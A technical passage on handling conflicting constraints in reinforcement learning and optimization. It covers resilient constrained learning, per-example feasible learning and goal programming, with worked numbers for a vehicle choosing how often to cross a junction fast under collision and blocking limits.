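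Some algorithms already correct for scale. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) presents a controller that is invariant to the relative scales of reward and cost. This makes it easier to tune but doesn't settle how two costs should compare with each other, so the check is still worth running.

Rescaling a cost also changes the speed of learning. Doubling the cost doubles both the multiplier's steps and the effect of each step, so dividing that multiplier's learning rate by four compensates. With a capped method, doubling one cap at a time is easier than rescaling the costs and has the same effect on the solution. Results in deep reinforcement learning vary between runs, so each version needs several random seeds. A change larger than this variation shows that the policy depends on the units or the caps, and someone should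 then decide which limit the policy may exceed.

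## Relaxing the limits at a stated price

In *resilient constrained learning*, the designer sets a penalty before training for exceeding each limit. The limits then become variables, and the optimizer raises each one until the penalty for a further increase would outweigh the gain. The relaxed problem has a solution even when the original limits conflict, and its multipliers stay finite. But at the junction, the designer's choice of penalty can put the share of fast crossings anywhere from just above 40% to 100%, even if the penalty is the same for both limits.

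### The relaxed problem and its equilibrium

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, introduced the method for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. They took the name from ecology, where a resilient system adapts to a disruption by changing how it operates. For a CMDP, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi,\;u\ge 0}\; J(\pi)-h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i+u_i\quad\text{for every } i.$$

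Here $u_i$ is the increase in limit $i$, and $h$ is the *relaxation cost*, a convex function that is zero when no limit moves and grows as the limits rise. The increases are slack variables, and a linear $h$ gives the fixed penalty weights described earlier.

Let $P(u)$ be the best reward available once the limits have risen by $u$. Raising a limit never lowers $P$, because every policy that was allowed before is still allowed. $P$ is also concave, so each further increase gains no more than the one before it. The slope of $P$ in the direction of limit $i$ is the multiplier $\lambda_i$. A *resilient equilibrium* is a set of increases $u^*$ at which

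$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial u_i}(u^*)=\lambda_i^*(u^*)\quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $\lambda^*(u^*)$ are optimal multipliers for the relaxed limits. In other words, the marginal cost of relaxing each limit equals the marginal gain in the objective.

Suppose only constraint A applies at the junction and the relaxation cost is $5u_A^2$. Raising the limit by a small amount adds the same amount to the reward, so the marginal gain is 1. The marginal cost is $10u_A$, which reaches 1 at $u_A=0.1$, so the vehicle crosses fast 40% of the time.

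With both constraints and a relaxation cost of $5(u_A^2+u_B^2)$, the solution is the same as under a quadratic penalty of weight 10. The value of $x$ is 0.45, with A's limit raised by 0.15 and B's by 0.05. Raising A's limit by another 0.01 would add about 0.015 to the relaxation cost. It would also increase the reward by 0.01, and B's limit could then be raised by 0.01 less, which would reduce the relaxation cost by about 0.005. These changes approximately cancel.

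As with slack variables, every policy is feasible once the increases are large enough. Very large increases are never worthwhile, because the reward is bounded and the relaxation cost isn't. We can therefore restrict the search to a closed and bounded set of policies and increases, where a continuous objective always has a maximum. Hounie and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and that it is unique if $h$ is strictly convex.

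Because the equilibrium depends only on slopes, adding a constant to the reward doesn't change it. Normalised multipliers lack this property.

### How a quadratic cost bounds the multipliers

Suppose the relaxation cost is $h(u)=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|u\|^2$. The Lagrangian of the relaxed problem is

$$J(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big)+\sum_i\Big(\lambda_iu_i-\frac{\beta}{2}u_i^2\Big).$$

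Only the last sum contains the increases. Its derivative with respect to $u_i$ is $\lambda_i-\beta u_i$, which is zero at

$$u_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\beta}.$$

Substituting this value leaves $\lambda_i^2/(2\beta)$ for each constraint, so the dual function becomes

$$g_\beta(\lambda)=g(\lambda)+\frac{1}{2\beta}\|\lambda\|^2.$$

At the junction, $g$ alone has no minimum, because along the crease $\lambda_A=1+\lambda_B$ it equals $0.3-0.2\lambda_B$, which keeps falling as $\lambda_B$ grows. With $\beta=10$, the new term adds $\big((1+\lambda_B)^2+\lambda_B^2\big)/20$, which eventually outweighs that fall. The total is smallest at $\lambda_A=1.5$ and $\lambda_B=0.5$, and dividing these values by 10 gives the increases of 0.15 and 0.05.

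The multiplier update changes accordingly:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\Big\{0,\;\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)\lambda_i+\alpha\,\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big)\Big\}.$$

Each update now shrinks the multiplier by a fraction $\alpha/\beta$ before adding the latest violation. If $\alpha\le\beta$ and no policy can exceed limit $i$ by more than $V_i$, a multiplier that starts at zero never exceeds $\beta V_i$. At the junction, setting $\beta=10$ caps the multipliers at 7 for A and 5 for B.

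With a step size of 0.1, the sum of the junction's multipliers approaches 2 instead of rising by 0.02 at every update. Under plain dual ascent, however, the policy still alternates between always crossing fast and always crossing slowly, and about 45% of crossings are fast in the long run.

The bounded multipliers also recover quickly. If the city drops constraint B, $\lambda_A$ takes about 12 updates to fall from 1.5 to its new equilibrium value of 1, however long the conflict lasted. Without the relaxation cost, recovery took hundreds or thousands of updates.

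The choice of $\beta$ determines both the multipliers and the policy:

| $\beta$ | $x$ | Increase in A's limit | Increase in B's limit | $\lambda_A$ | $\lambda_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.405 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.4005 | 0.1005 | 0.0995 | 100.5 | 99.5 |

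As $\beta$ grows, the policy approaches the least-squares compromise of 0.4, but the multipliers grow in proportion. Setting $\beta$ very high to keep the limits strict therefore brings back the large multipliers that destabilise training.

### Experiments in supervised learning

Hounie and colleagues addressed requirements that designers can't set accurately in advance. Even a very good estimate from data can make a barely feasible problem appear infeasible. If both of the junction's limits are 0.5, for example, an error of 0.01 in A's limit can leave no feasible policy. The same error moves the relaxed solution with $\beta=10$ only from 0.6 to 0.59.

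Hounie and colleagues' first experiment used *federated learning*, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one network without pooling their data. The loss on each client's data could exceed the average loss by only a fixed amount. This limit was hardest to satisfy for clients with many images from rare classes, and the method relaxed their limits most. The researchers then ranked the clients by test accuracy, separately for the relaxed and strict methods, and compared clients of equal rank.

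| Image set and imbalance ratio | Ranks with higher accuracy | Largest gain (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 10 | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR10, 20 | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 |

Most ranks gained a little, and a few lost a lot. Hounie and colleagues intended this, since the method sacrifices outliers to benefit the majority. But the original constraint was meant to protect clients whose data differed from the rest. The experiment shows that relaxing limits according to how hard they are to meet can remove protection from the clients who need it most.

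On test data, the strict method produced larger constraint violations for some outlying clients than the relaxed method did. Hounie and colleagues attribute this partly to overly strict requirements that the network met in training but not on new data.

In a second experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits correctly even when they were rotated, shifted or rescaled. The researchers built data sets that each contained only one of these transformations, but imposed the same limit for all three. The method relaxed the limit for the relevant transformation much less than the limits for the other two. On shifted digits, the method's accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 93.7% with strict limits and 94.6% with no limits.

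This is good evidence that the method can identify unsuitable requirements when they are only a means to accuracy, because test accuracy shows whether relaxing them helped. However, the extra speed from relaxing a collision limit does not show whether the extra collisions are acceptable.

### The reinforcement-learning version

Ding and colleagues extended the method to CMDPs. They proved that the best achievable reward is concave in the limits, even though the reward is not concave in the policy's action probabilities. This result gives the same equilibrium condition as in supervised learning.

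Their theorems replace Slater's condition with a weaker assumption. Some policy must satisfy the constraints with room to spare after some relaxation, which can be as large as necessary. Write $J^*$ and $h^*$ for the reward and relaxation cost at the solution. If a policy $\bar\pi$ has a margin of at least $c$ when the limits rise by $\bar u$, then each optimal multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda_i^*\;\le\;\frac{(J^*-h^*)-(J(\bar\pi)-h(\bar u))}{c}.$$

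At the junction with $\beta=10$, raising the limits by 0.25 and 0.15 gives $x=0.45$ a margin of 0.1 on both constraints. This choice has an objective value of $0.45-0.425=0.025$, while the solution has a value of $0.45-0.125=0.325$. Dividing the difference by the margin gives a bound of $(0.325-0.025)/0.1=3$. The actual multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5.

Ding and colleagues give two algorithms. The first updates the policy, the relaxations and the multipliers together in small steps. After $T$ steps, its average shortfall from the best objective and its average violations are at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as the corresponding method without relaxation. This guarantee covers only averages over the run, so the last policy may still be poor.

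The second algorithm predicts where the next step will lead and uses the gradient from that point. This damps the oscillation, and the last policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. The proof assumes a strongly convex relaxation cost, a starting distribution that includes every state, a small enough step size and a unique optimal pattern of state visits. It also uses exact policy values, and Ding and colleagues leave sample-based versions to future work.

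In both theorems, violation is measured against the relaxed limits. At the junction with $\beta=10$, a perfectly converged run therefore has zero violation, even though the vehicle exceeds the original collision limit by 0.15. Engineers should report the relaxations alongside any violation figures.

On a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions, the second algorithm converged with relaxation penalties of 0.03, 0.2 and 1 times the squared relaxation. The first did not converge at 0.03. In a monitoring task, a robot had to spend as much time as possible in one location and at least a minimum time in each of two others. Ding and colleagues deliberately set minimum times that the robot could not meet together. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, both algorithms relaxed the minimum that was harder to meet more than the other.

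They repeated the task on a larger grid with three areas, a coefficient of 0.08 and a step size of 0.05. Without relaxation, the second algorithm produced a policy that never monitored the main area, even though the reward was for monitoring it. With relaxation, the robot divided its time among all three areas and earned a higher reward.

The failure without relaxation fits the earlier calculations, because growing multipliers eventually leave the reward with almost no influence. The higher reward with relaxation is weaker evidence for the method, since some gain is expected when the robot is allowed to spend less time in the required areas. Whether the new balance is better depends on how much the two minimum times mattered.

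### One constraint for each training example

Ordinary supervised learning minimises a network's average loss, so low loss on easy examples can offset very high loss on a few hard ones. *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the loss on every training example to stay below a limit $\epsilon$. Training has no objective besides meeting these limits, and each example has its own multiplier. If two examples contradict each other, there may be no network that meets both limits, in which case their multipliers grow indefinitely.

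The resilient variant raises each example's limit by $u_i$ and minimises $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|u\|^2$. Because there is no reward to gain by relaxing the limits, the best increases are zero whenever the network can meet all the original limits together. When it can't, the solution minimises the sum of squared violations, regardless of $\beta$. At the junction, dropping the reward would likewise give $x=0.4$ for every $\beta$.

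The value of $\beta$ still affects training, because it determines how fast old violations fade from the multipliers. Ramirez and colleagues tested this by training networks to estimate a person's age from one of 4,438 photographs, with a loss limit of zero. This limit was unattainable because some photographs appeared more than once with different ages. Ages were on a standardised scale, and the results are averages over five runs:

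| Training method | Mean squared error on test data | Largest squared error in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Strict limits | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Relaxed limits, $\beta=1$ | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Relaxed limits, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Relaxed limits, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Relaxed limits, $\beta=0.001$ | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Relaxed limits, $\beta=0.0001$ | 0.37 | 2.58 |

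Ramirez and colleagues blame the growing multipliers for the poor results with strict limits. But another table in the same paper reverses the order, with test errors of 0.41 for strict limits and 0.45 for average loss at the same limit of zero. The relaxed version with $\beta=0.001$ scores 0.38 in both tables, so its advantage looks more reliable than that of ordinary training over strict limits. They also warn that finding a good $\beta$ may take extensive tuning.

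On CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, the network could fit nearly all the data, so relaxation was less necessary. With a loss limit of zero, test accuracy was about 93% whether the network was trained on average loss, with strict limits or with relaxed limits. The largest test loss was 12.8 for average loss, 16.1 for strict limits and 7.2 for relaxed limits with $\beta=0.001$.

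The resilient problem is mathematically equivalent to minimising the squared excess losses directly, without multipliers, but the two formulations can give very different results in training. In the main comparison at the same limit, the simpler direct method reached only 87% accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems from squaring the losses.

They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1 8B on pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. Compared with training on average loss, training with relaxed limits reduced the largest test loss from 3.395 to 2.693 but raised the average from 0.395 to 0.424. They did not test different relaxation settings because training took too many resources, so it is unclear how much the relaxation contributed.

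### Relaxation as weight decay

Several later methods use the relaxation mainly to make training easier. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) limits the error at each future time step separately, so that a forecast can't be accurate for tomorrow but useless for next month. It attributes the benefit of relaxation to the extra term in the dual function that regularises the multipliers.

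Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, apply relaxation to the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They require each layer to reduce the expected loss by a set fraction compared with the layer before. Their theory assumes that some network meets all these requirements with room to spare. They relax the requirements to make this assumption hold, so a layer may reduce the loss by less than the designer originally asked.

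The constrained networks generally performed better than the unconstrained ones on noisy inputs. Llama-3.1 8B trained with the layer constraints won 50% of comparisons with the unconstrained version on clean inputs and 69.93% on inputs with heavy noise. In video denoising at noise levels beyond those in training, the constrained networks did better in five of nine cases, about the same in three and slightly worse in one. These results support the layer constraints, but they don't isolate the effect of relaxing them.

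For the language experiments, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues implement relaxation as *weight decay* on the multipliers, which shrinks each one slightly at every update. Their published formula multiplies the old value by $1-1/\beta$, whereas a gradient step on the relaxed dual multiplies it by $1-\alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The difference matters when $\beta$ is supposed to be the penalty coefficient on violations. With the published factor, the multiplier settles at $\alpha\beta$ times the violation, so the effective coefficient changes with the learning rate. At the junction, with $\beta=10$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the effective coefficient is 1, and the vehicle always crosses fast.

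### Whether the method finds the right limits

Hounie and colleagues describe their method as automating the choice of constraint levels during training, and it does spare the designer from finding a feasible combination by trial and error. But the result is only as good as the relaxation cost. This is explicit when each limit has its own coefficient. With coefficients of 40 for A and 10 for B, the increases in the junction's limits become 0.06 and 0.14, and $x$ falls from 0.45 to 0.36. No property of the junction determines whether 40 or 10 is the right coefficient for collisions.

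A penalty may still be easier to discuss than a limit. With $\beta=10$, the marginal penalty reaches 1 when the collision rate is 0.1 above its limit, at which point one more collision cancels the reward from one fast crossing. Below that point, each collision counts for less, and the first few above the limit add almost no penalty. A road-safety office can see what this implies and object to it more easily than it could object to a multiplier cap that an engineer chose to keep training stable.

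The method can also relax feasible limits. It did so at the junction with constraint A alone, because a quadratic cost, like a quadratic penalty on slack, relaxes every limit that restricts the reward. Hounie and colleagues consider this desirable, because the designer may have misjudged a limit that greatly reduces performance.

That reasoning is risky for safety limits, which often reduce reward a lot because the dangerous behaviour is highly rewarded. If the reward for crossing fast doubles, the relaxation of A's limit also doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2, although a collision is just as harmful as before. A designer who wants to relax limits only when they conflict can add a large enough linear term to the relaxation penalty, which makes the penalty exact.

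The method can raise any limit unless the designer fixes that limit's increase at zero. If the designer does this for A, B's limit rises by the whole gap of 0.2, and $x$ is 0.3. With $\beta=10$, the multipliers are 3 for A and 2 for B. If the designer fixes both increases at zero, the problem is infeasible again, so any limits that may never be relaxed must be compatible with each other.

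## Goal programming

Goal programming is a branch of optimization that treats requirements as targets, not all of which are expected to be met. The designer decides which requirements every solution must meet and which are targets it should come close to, then chooses how to add up the misses. Depending on these choices, the vehicle at the junction crosses fast 30% to 50% of the time, and it can do so more often if reward is also a target.

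### A method for contradictory constraints

Goal programming grew out of a formula for executive pay. Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson (1955), in *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, used linear programming to estimate parameters where least squares was difficult or impossible to apply. González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, explain that the formula was for executives in a division of General Electric and had to satisfy conditions, for example on the signs of its coefficients. Minimising squared errors under such conditions is a quadratic program, which nobody could solve in the mid-1950s. Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson minimised the sum of the absolute errors instead. They made this a linear program by splitting each error into two non-negative variables, one for estimates that were too low and one for estimates that were too high.

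The name came six years later, in an appendix to Charnes and Cooper's book *Management Models and Industrial Applications of Linear Programming*. People now use goal programming mainly for decisions with several aims, so González-Pachón and Romero find it paradoxical that the appendix didn't discuss such a decision. Its subject was linear programs whose constraints contradict each other. The example was a machine-loading problem:

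$$3x_1+2x_2\le 12,\quad 5x_1\le 10,\quad x_1+x_2\ge 8,\quad -x_1+x_2\ge 4,\quad x_1,x_2\ge 0.$$

Dividing the first constraint by 2 gives $1.5x_1+x_2\le 6$, so $x_1+x_2$ can't exceed 6 and the third constraint can't be satisfied. Charnes and Cooper kept the first two constraints and turned the third and fourth into goals, to be met as closely as possible.

González-Pachón and Romero print two versions of the resulting program and present one as the linear form of the other, but the two have different solutions. The version with absolute values penalises deviations above or below the targets of 8 and 4. Its solution, $x_1=0.8$ and $x_2=4.8$, misses the target of 8 by 2.4 and meets the target of 4 exactly. The linear version penalises only shortfalls. Its solution, $x_1=0$ and $x_2=6$, misses the target of 8 by 2 and exceeds the target of 4 by 2. Since the original constraints were minimums,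 only the linear version measures how badly a solution violates them.

In *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) dated goal programming to about 1952 and described it as a work horse, meant to be rugged and easy to use. James Ignizio used it in the early 1960s to place antennas for the Apollo moon programme.

### Goals and deviation variables

Each goal has a quantity $f_i(x)$ and a target $t_i$. Two *deviation variables* record the difference between them:

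$$f_i(x)+n_i-p_i=t_i,\qquad n_i\ge 0,\; p_i\ge 0.$$

The *under-achievement* $n_i$ is the amount by which the quantity falls below its target, and the *over-achievement* $p_i$ is the amount by which the quantity exceeds the target. At most one of them is positive in a sensible solution. If the target is a minimum, such as a service level, the designer doesn't want under-achievement. If it is a maximum, such as a limit on collisions, the designer doesn't want over-achievement, which plays the same role as a slack variable. Both deviations are unwanted if the quantity should hit its target exactly.

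The junction's limits are both maximums, so the goals are

$$x+n_A-p_A=0.3,\qquad (1-x)+n_B-p_B=0.5,$$

and the unwanted deviations are $p_A$ and $p_B$. These are the violations of A and B. If the vehicle crosses fast 20% of the time, for example, $n_A$ is 0.1 and $p_B$ is 0.3.

An *achievement function* combines the unwanted deviations into the quantity that the program minimises. Despite its name, it measures how far the solution falls short of the goals. González-Pachón and Romero connect this approach with the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people in complex organisations don't maximise anything but look for results that are satisfactory and sufficient, which he called *satisficing*. A goal program follows this idea in that doing better than a target doesn't reduce the achievement function any further.

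*Hard constraints* are the requirements that have no deviation variables. Charnes and Cooper point out that any $x$ that meets the hard constraints also satisfies the goal equations, because each pair of deviations can independently absorb any remaining difference. The achievement function can't fall below zero if its weights are non-negative. A linear goal program therefore has a solution whenever its hard constraints are compatible, however badly its goals conflict.

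In a CMDP, the equations for the visit frequencies must stay hard, but some policy always satisfies them. The designer may add other hard constraints but must then check that they are compatible. If A is hard and B is a goal, the vehicle crosses fast 30% of the time. If both are hard, the problem is infeasible again.

### Weighted, preemptive and Chebyshev forms

*Weighted goal programming* minimises a weighted sum of the deviations,

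$$\min\;\sum_i(\alpha_i n_i+\beta_i p_i),$$

where the weight on any deviation that is not unwanted is zero. With a weight of 2 on A and 1 on B, the sum between the junction's two limits is $2(x-0.3)+(0.5-x)=x-0.1$. This is smallest at $x=0.3$, so B takes the whole miss of 0.2. Reversing the weights gives $x=0.5$. With equal weights the sum is 0.2 everywhere between the limits, and the program has no preference among those policies. The softened problem with equal penalty weights chose $x=0.5$ only because it also contained the reward.

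*Preemptive goal programming*, also known as lexicographic, sorts the goals into priority levels $h_1,\dots,h_Q$ and minimises a list of sums in order:

$$\operatorname{lex\,min}\;\Big[\sum_{i\in h_1}(\alpha_i n_i+\beta_i p_i),\;\dots,\;\sum_{i\in h_Q}(\alpha_i n_i+\beta_i p_i)\Big].$$

A solver can do this in stages. It minimises the sum for the top level, adds a constraint that fixes the sum at that minimum, and then does the same for each lower level in turn. Suppose A has priority at the junction. The smallest possible $p_A$ is zero, which any $x$ up to 0.3 achieves. Among these policies, $p_B=0.5-x$ is smallest at $x=0.3$. If B has priority, any $x$ from 0.5 upwards gives $p_B=0$, and the solver chooses $x=0.5$ because $p_A$ is smallest there, at 0.2.

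Charnes and Cooper express the ranking with symbolic weights $M_1, M_2,\dots$ such that no multiple of $M_2$ reaches $M_1$, so no improvement in a lower goal can compensate for even the smallest loss in a higher one. In a linear program, ordinary weights give the same solutions if they are far enough apart, and at the junction any ratio of weights above 1 is large enough. It is hard to know how large the ratio must be in general, which is why AEMO's penalty factors can reverse the intended order of priority in a big conflict. Solving for the goals in stages, highest priority first, removes the need to choose weights.

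The same quantity can appear at more than one priority level. A textbook chapter from Texas A&M University (2023) gives the example of someone who wants first an income of at least $10,000, then at least 20 hours of leisure a week, and then an income of at least $12,000. A city could similarly rank a collision rate of at most 0.45 first, B's blocking limit second and a collision rate of at most 0.3 third. The vehicle would then cross fast 45% of the time. This ranking protects people from the worst collision rates without putting the stricter collision limit ahead of the blocking limit.

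*Chebyshev goal programming* minimises the largest weighted deviation:

$$\min\; D\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_i n_i+\beta_i p_i\le D\quad\text{for every } i.$$

With equal weights, the largest deviation at the junction is smallest at $x=0.4$, where $x-0.3=0.5-x$. Doubling A's weight moves the solution to $x\approx 0.367$, where B's deviation is twice A's. Charnes and Cooper find the largest deviation a naturally appealing measure for questions of equity, such as how a state should divide funds among its colleges.

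| Form | Weights or ranking | $x$ | Miss on A | Miss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 2 on A, 1 on B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Weighted | 1 on A, 2 on B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Preemptive | A first | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Preemptive | B first | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chebyshev | equal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chebyshev | 2 on A, 1 on B | 0.367 | 0.067 | 0.133 |

González-Pachón and Romero regard the weighted and Chebyshev forms as opposite poles. The weighted form gets the best total but can be extremely biased against one goal, while the Chebyshev form is balanced but can have a poor total. They describe a mixture that minimises

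$$(1-\lambda)\,D+\lambda\sum_i(\alpha_i n_i+\beta_i p_i),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1,$$

and say that it can give intermediate solutions, if they exist. At the junction they hardly do. With weights of 2 and 1, the solution is 0.367 for every $\lambda$ below one half and 0.3 for every $\lambda$ above it. Only at exactly one half are the values in between optimal, and then they all tie.

Combining the forms in stages is more useful. The Chebyshev form has the same defect as a penalty on the largest slack. That penalty let the vehicle exceed the school limit of 0.2 by 0.1, because the junction already forced a deviation of 0.1. A preemptive program can minimise the largest deviation first, then the sum of the deviations, then the lost reward. The first stage gives $x=0.4$, the second brings use of the short cut past the school back within its limit, and the third raises it to exactly that limit.

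All three forms penalize each further unit of deviation from a goal equally, but a designer may think that a small deviation matters little and a large one a great deal. Charnes and Cooper show how to express this with a penalty made of straight segments that get steeper, which keeps the program linear. In the junction example, if each unit of violation of either goal adds 1 to the penalty up to a violation of 0.1 and 3 beyond it, the policy with the smallest total penalty is $x=0.4$. Their example comes from the US Coast Guard, which had to decide what share of oil transfers between ships and shore to monitor. The penalty was flat between 20% and 40% and sloped on either side. Its shape reflected partly how confident the managers were about the link between monitoring and spills, and partly their preferences.

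### Reward as another goal

Goal programming has no separate reward to maximise, so the designer has to give reward a target as well. Crossing fast every time earns 1, which makes 1 the most ambitious target at the junction:

$$x+n_R-p_R=1,$$

where the unwanted deviation is the lost reward $n_R=1-x$.

| Form | $x$ without the reward goal | $x$ with the reward goal |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted, 2 on A, 1 on B, 0.5 on reward | 0.3 | 0.3 |
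| Weighted, 2 on A, 1 on B, 1.5 on reward | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weighted, 2 on A, 1 on B, 3 on reward | 0.3 | 1 |
| Preemptive, A then B then reward | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Preemptive, A and B together with equal weights, then reward | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chebyshev, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.65 |

In the weighted form, a modest weight on reward changes nothing, but a slightly larger one moves the whole violation from B to A. With a weight above 2, the vehicle always crosses fast and exceeds A's limit by 0.7. Ranking reward last prevents it from overriding the limits, but A's limit can still be exceeded to meet B's. If A and B share the top level with equal weights, there is a tie between 0.3 and 0.5, which reward breaks in favour of faster crossing.

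The Chebyshev result is the most alarming because the equal weights look neutral. The vehicle would exceed the collision limit by 0.35 to lose no more than 0.35 of its reward. Normalised multipliers gave the same policy when the reward was $x-1$, for the same reason. Lowering the reward target to 0.5 brings $x$ back to 0.4. Choosing a reward target in the Chebyshev form is therefore a safety decision, even if the person who sets it thinks only about speed.

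### Deviations in different units

A sum of deviations is meaningless if one goal is measured in collisions and another in megawatts. González-Pachón and Romero compare it to adding kilos of potatoes to pints of beer. The usual fix is to divide each deviation by a normalising factor $K_i$ before applying a preference weight $W_i$, so an unwanted over-achievement has the coefficient $\beta_i=W_i/K_i$. A common choice is $K_i=t_i$, which expresses each deviation as a percentage of its target $t_i$.

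Measuring shortfalls as percentages favours the goal with the tighter limit, as under least squares. With equal preference weights, the junction's sum becomes $p_A/0.3+p_B/0.5$, and the solution is $x=0.3$. But the road-safety office could also state its limit as a minimum, "at least 70% of crossings without a collision risk", which allows exactly the same policies. A's shortfall is still $x-0.3$, but it is now divided by 0.7, which is larger than B's 0.5, so the solution becomes $x=0.5$. Rewording the limit therefore moves the whole shortfall from B to A. The Chebyshev form is less sensitive, and its solution moves only from 0.375 to about 0.417.

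Dividing by the target also fails if the target is zero, as González-Pachón and Romero note. Safety limits are often zero, including the collision limit in the multi-agent experiments of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues. For other methods, González-Pachón and Romero refer readers to Tamiz, Jones and Romero (1998), in *Goal programming for decision making*. One method is to divide by the range between the best and worst possible values. Both of the junction's costs range from 0 to 1, so this leaves the deviations unchanged, and the preference weights must explicitly determine the trade-off between them.

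### Solutions that are worse on every count

Critics' stronger objection was that a goal program can return a solution even when another is better for some goals and worse for none. Economists call a solution *efficient*, or Pareto-optimal, if no such improvement exists. Researchers debated the objection in operational-research journals in the 1980s, from Zeleny's *The pros and cons of goal programming* (1981) to a reply by Ignizio (1989).

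Ogryczak (1994), in *A Goal Programming model of the reference point method*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to make both $x_1$ and $x_2$ as small as possible subject to $3x_1+4x_2\ge 30$, $x_1\ge 2$ and $x_2\ge 3$. If the targets are 5 and 5, the program returns exactly (5, 5), because it has no reason to go lower. But about (4.29, 4.29) also meets the constraints, and it is better on both counts. The problem arises when a target is too easy:

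| Targets | Weighted solution | Chebyshev solution | A better solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (4.29, 4.29) |
| (1, 8) | (2, 8) | (2, 6.89) | (2, 6) |
| (8, 2) | (8, 3) | (6.89, 3) | (6, 3) |

Ogryczak penalises values below the targets nearly as much as values above them, although lower is better. A defender of goal programming could fairly object to this. According to E. El-Durzi's review of Romero's *Handbook of Critical Issues in Goal Programming* (1991), Romero blamed careless formulation of this sort for most of the method's disappointing results. But penalising only values above the targets doesn't remove the problem here, because the good and bad solutions in each row of weighted results then tie, and a solver may return either.

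Solvers do sometimes return an inefficient solution when an efficient one scores equally well. When Ogryczak required $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be integers, the Chebyshev form gave inefficient solutions for six of eight pairs of targets, and in three of those six an efficient solution had an equally good score. Ignizio had earlier rejected an attack on integer goal programming because it offered a few "counterexamples" and no mathematical proof. A single valid counterexample shows that a method can return an inferior solution, though not that this happens often or is hard to fix.

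Inefficient solutions are easy to repair. González-Pachón and Romero say that the critics exaggerated the problem, and they list several remedies from the 1980s and 1990s. Edward Hannan devised a test for efficiency, and Mehrdad Tamiz and Dylan Jones devised a general procedure for restoring it. The simplest remedy, by Abu Masud and Ching-Lai Hwang, adds a last priority level that maximises the wanted deviations. Suppose the vehicle at the junction can afterwards take either of two equally safe routes, one of which earns an extra 0.5. If the reward target is 0.4, crossing fast 40% of the time meets it on either route, so the program may choose the one with the lower reward. Maximising $p_R$ at the last level selects the better route and leaves the results at higher levels unchanged.

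Ogryczak's own solution gives the wanted deviations negative weights, so that beating a target improves the score. For quantities that should be small, the program minimises the largest value of $w_ip_i-v_in_i$ and breaks ties by minimising the sum of these terms. The positive weights $v_i$ must be smaller than $w_i$, because otherwise the solver could improve the score by increasing both deviations of a goal together. He proves that the result is always efficient and that it meets every target whenever some solution does.

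Applied only to the junction's two limits, this version still gives $x=0.4$, since neither limit has room to spare there. If B's limit were 0.75, any $x$ from 0.25 to 0.3 would meet both limits. An ordinary goal program would rate all these values equally, while Ogryczak's would select 0.275, which leaves a margin of 0.025 on each side. Ogryczak's version gives up Simon's idea that satisfactory is enough, and Ogryczak acknowledges that negative weights are a crucial departure from the traditional philosophy. Jones and Tamiz (2010), in *Detection and Restoration of Pareto Inefficiency*, take the milder view that goal programming already combines satisficing with elements of optimising.

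González-Pachón and Romero mention that efficient solutions in engineering design can be very unstable, so a slightly inferior but stable solution may be better.

### Rankings that leave goals with no effect

Once one level of a preemptive program has a single best solution, every goal below that level is redundant. At the junction, ranking A first, B second and reward third leaves only $x=0.3$ after the second stage, so changing the reward target would not change the policy.

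Amador and Romero (1989) examined 20 published goal programming models and found that almost 26% of the priority levels were redundant. González-Pachón and Romero report that all but one of the models had at least one redundant level, and about half had two or more. They call the goals in redundant levels "mere ornaments".

A lower-priority goal can lose its influence because there are too many priority levels or because a higher-priority target is too ambitious. If the road-safety office asks for a collision rate of zero and its goal comes first, the only solution is $x=0$ and B has no influence. B also has no influence if the designer penalises deviations both above and below the original target of 0.3, because the first stage then fixes $x$ at exactly 0.3 before the solver reaches B.

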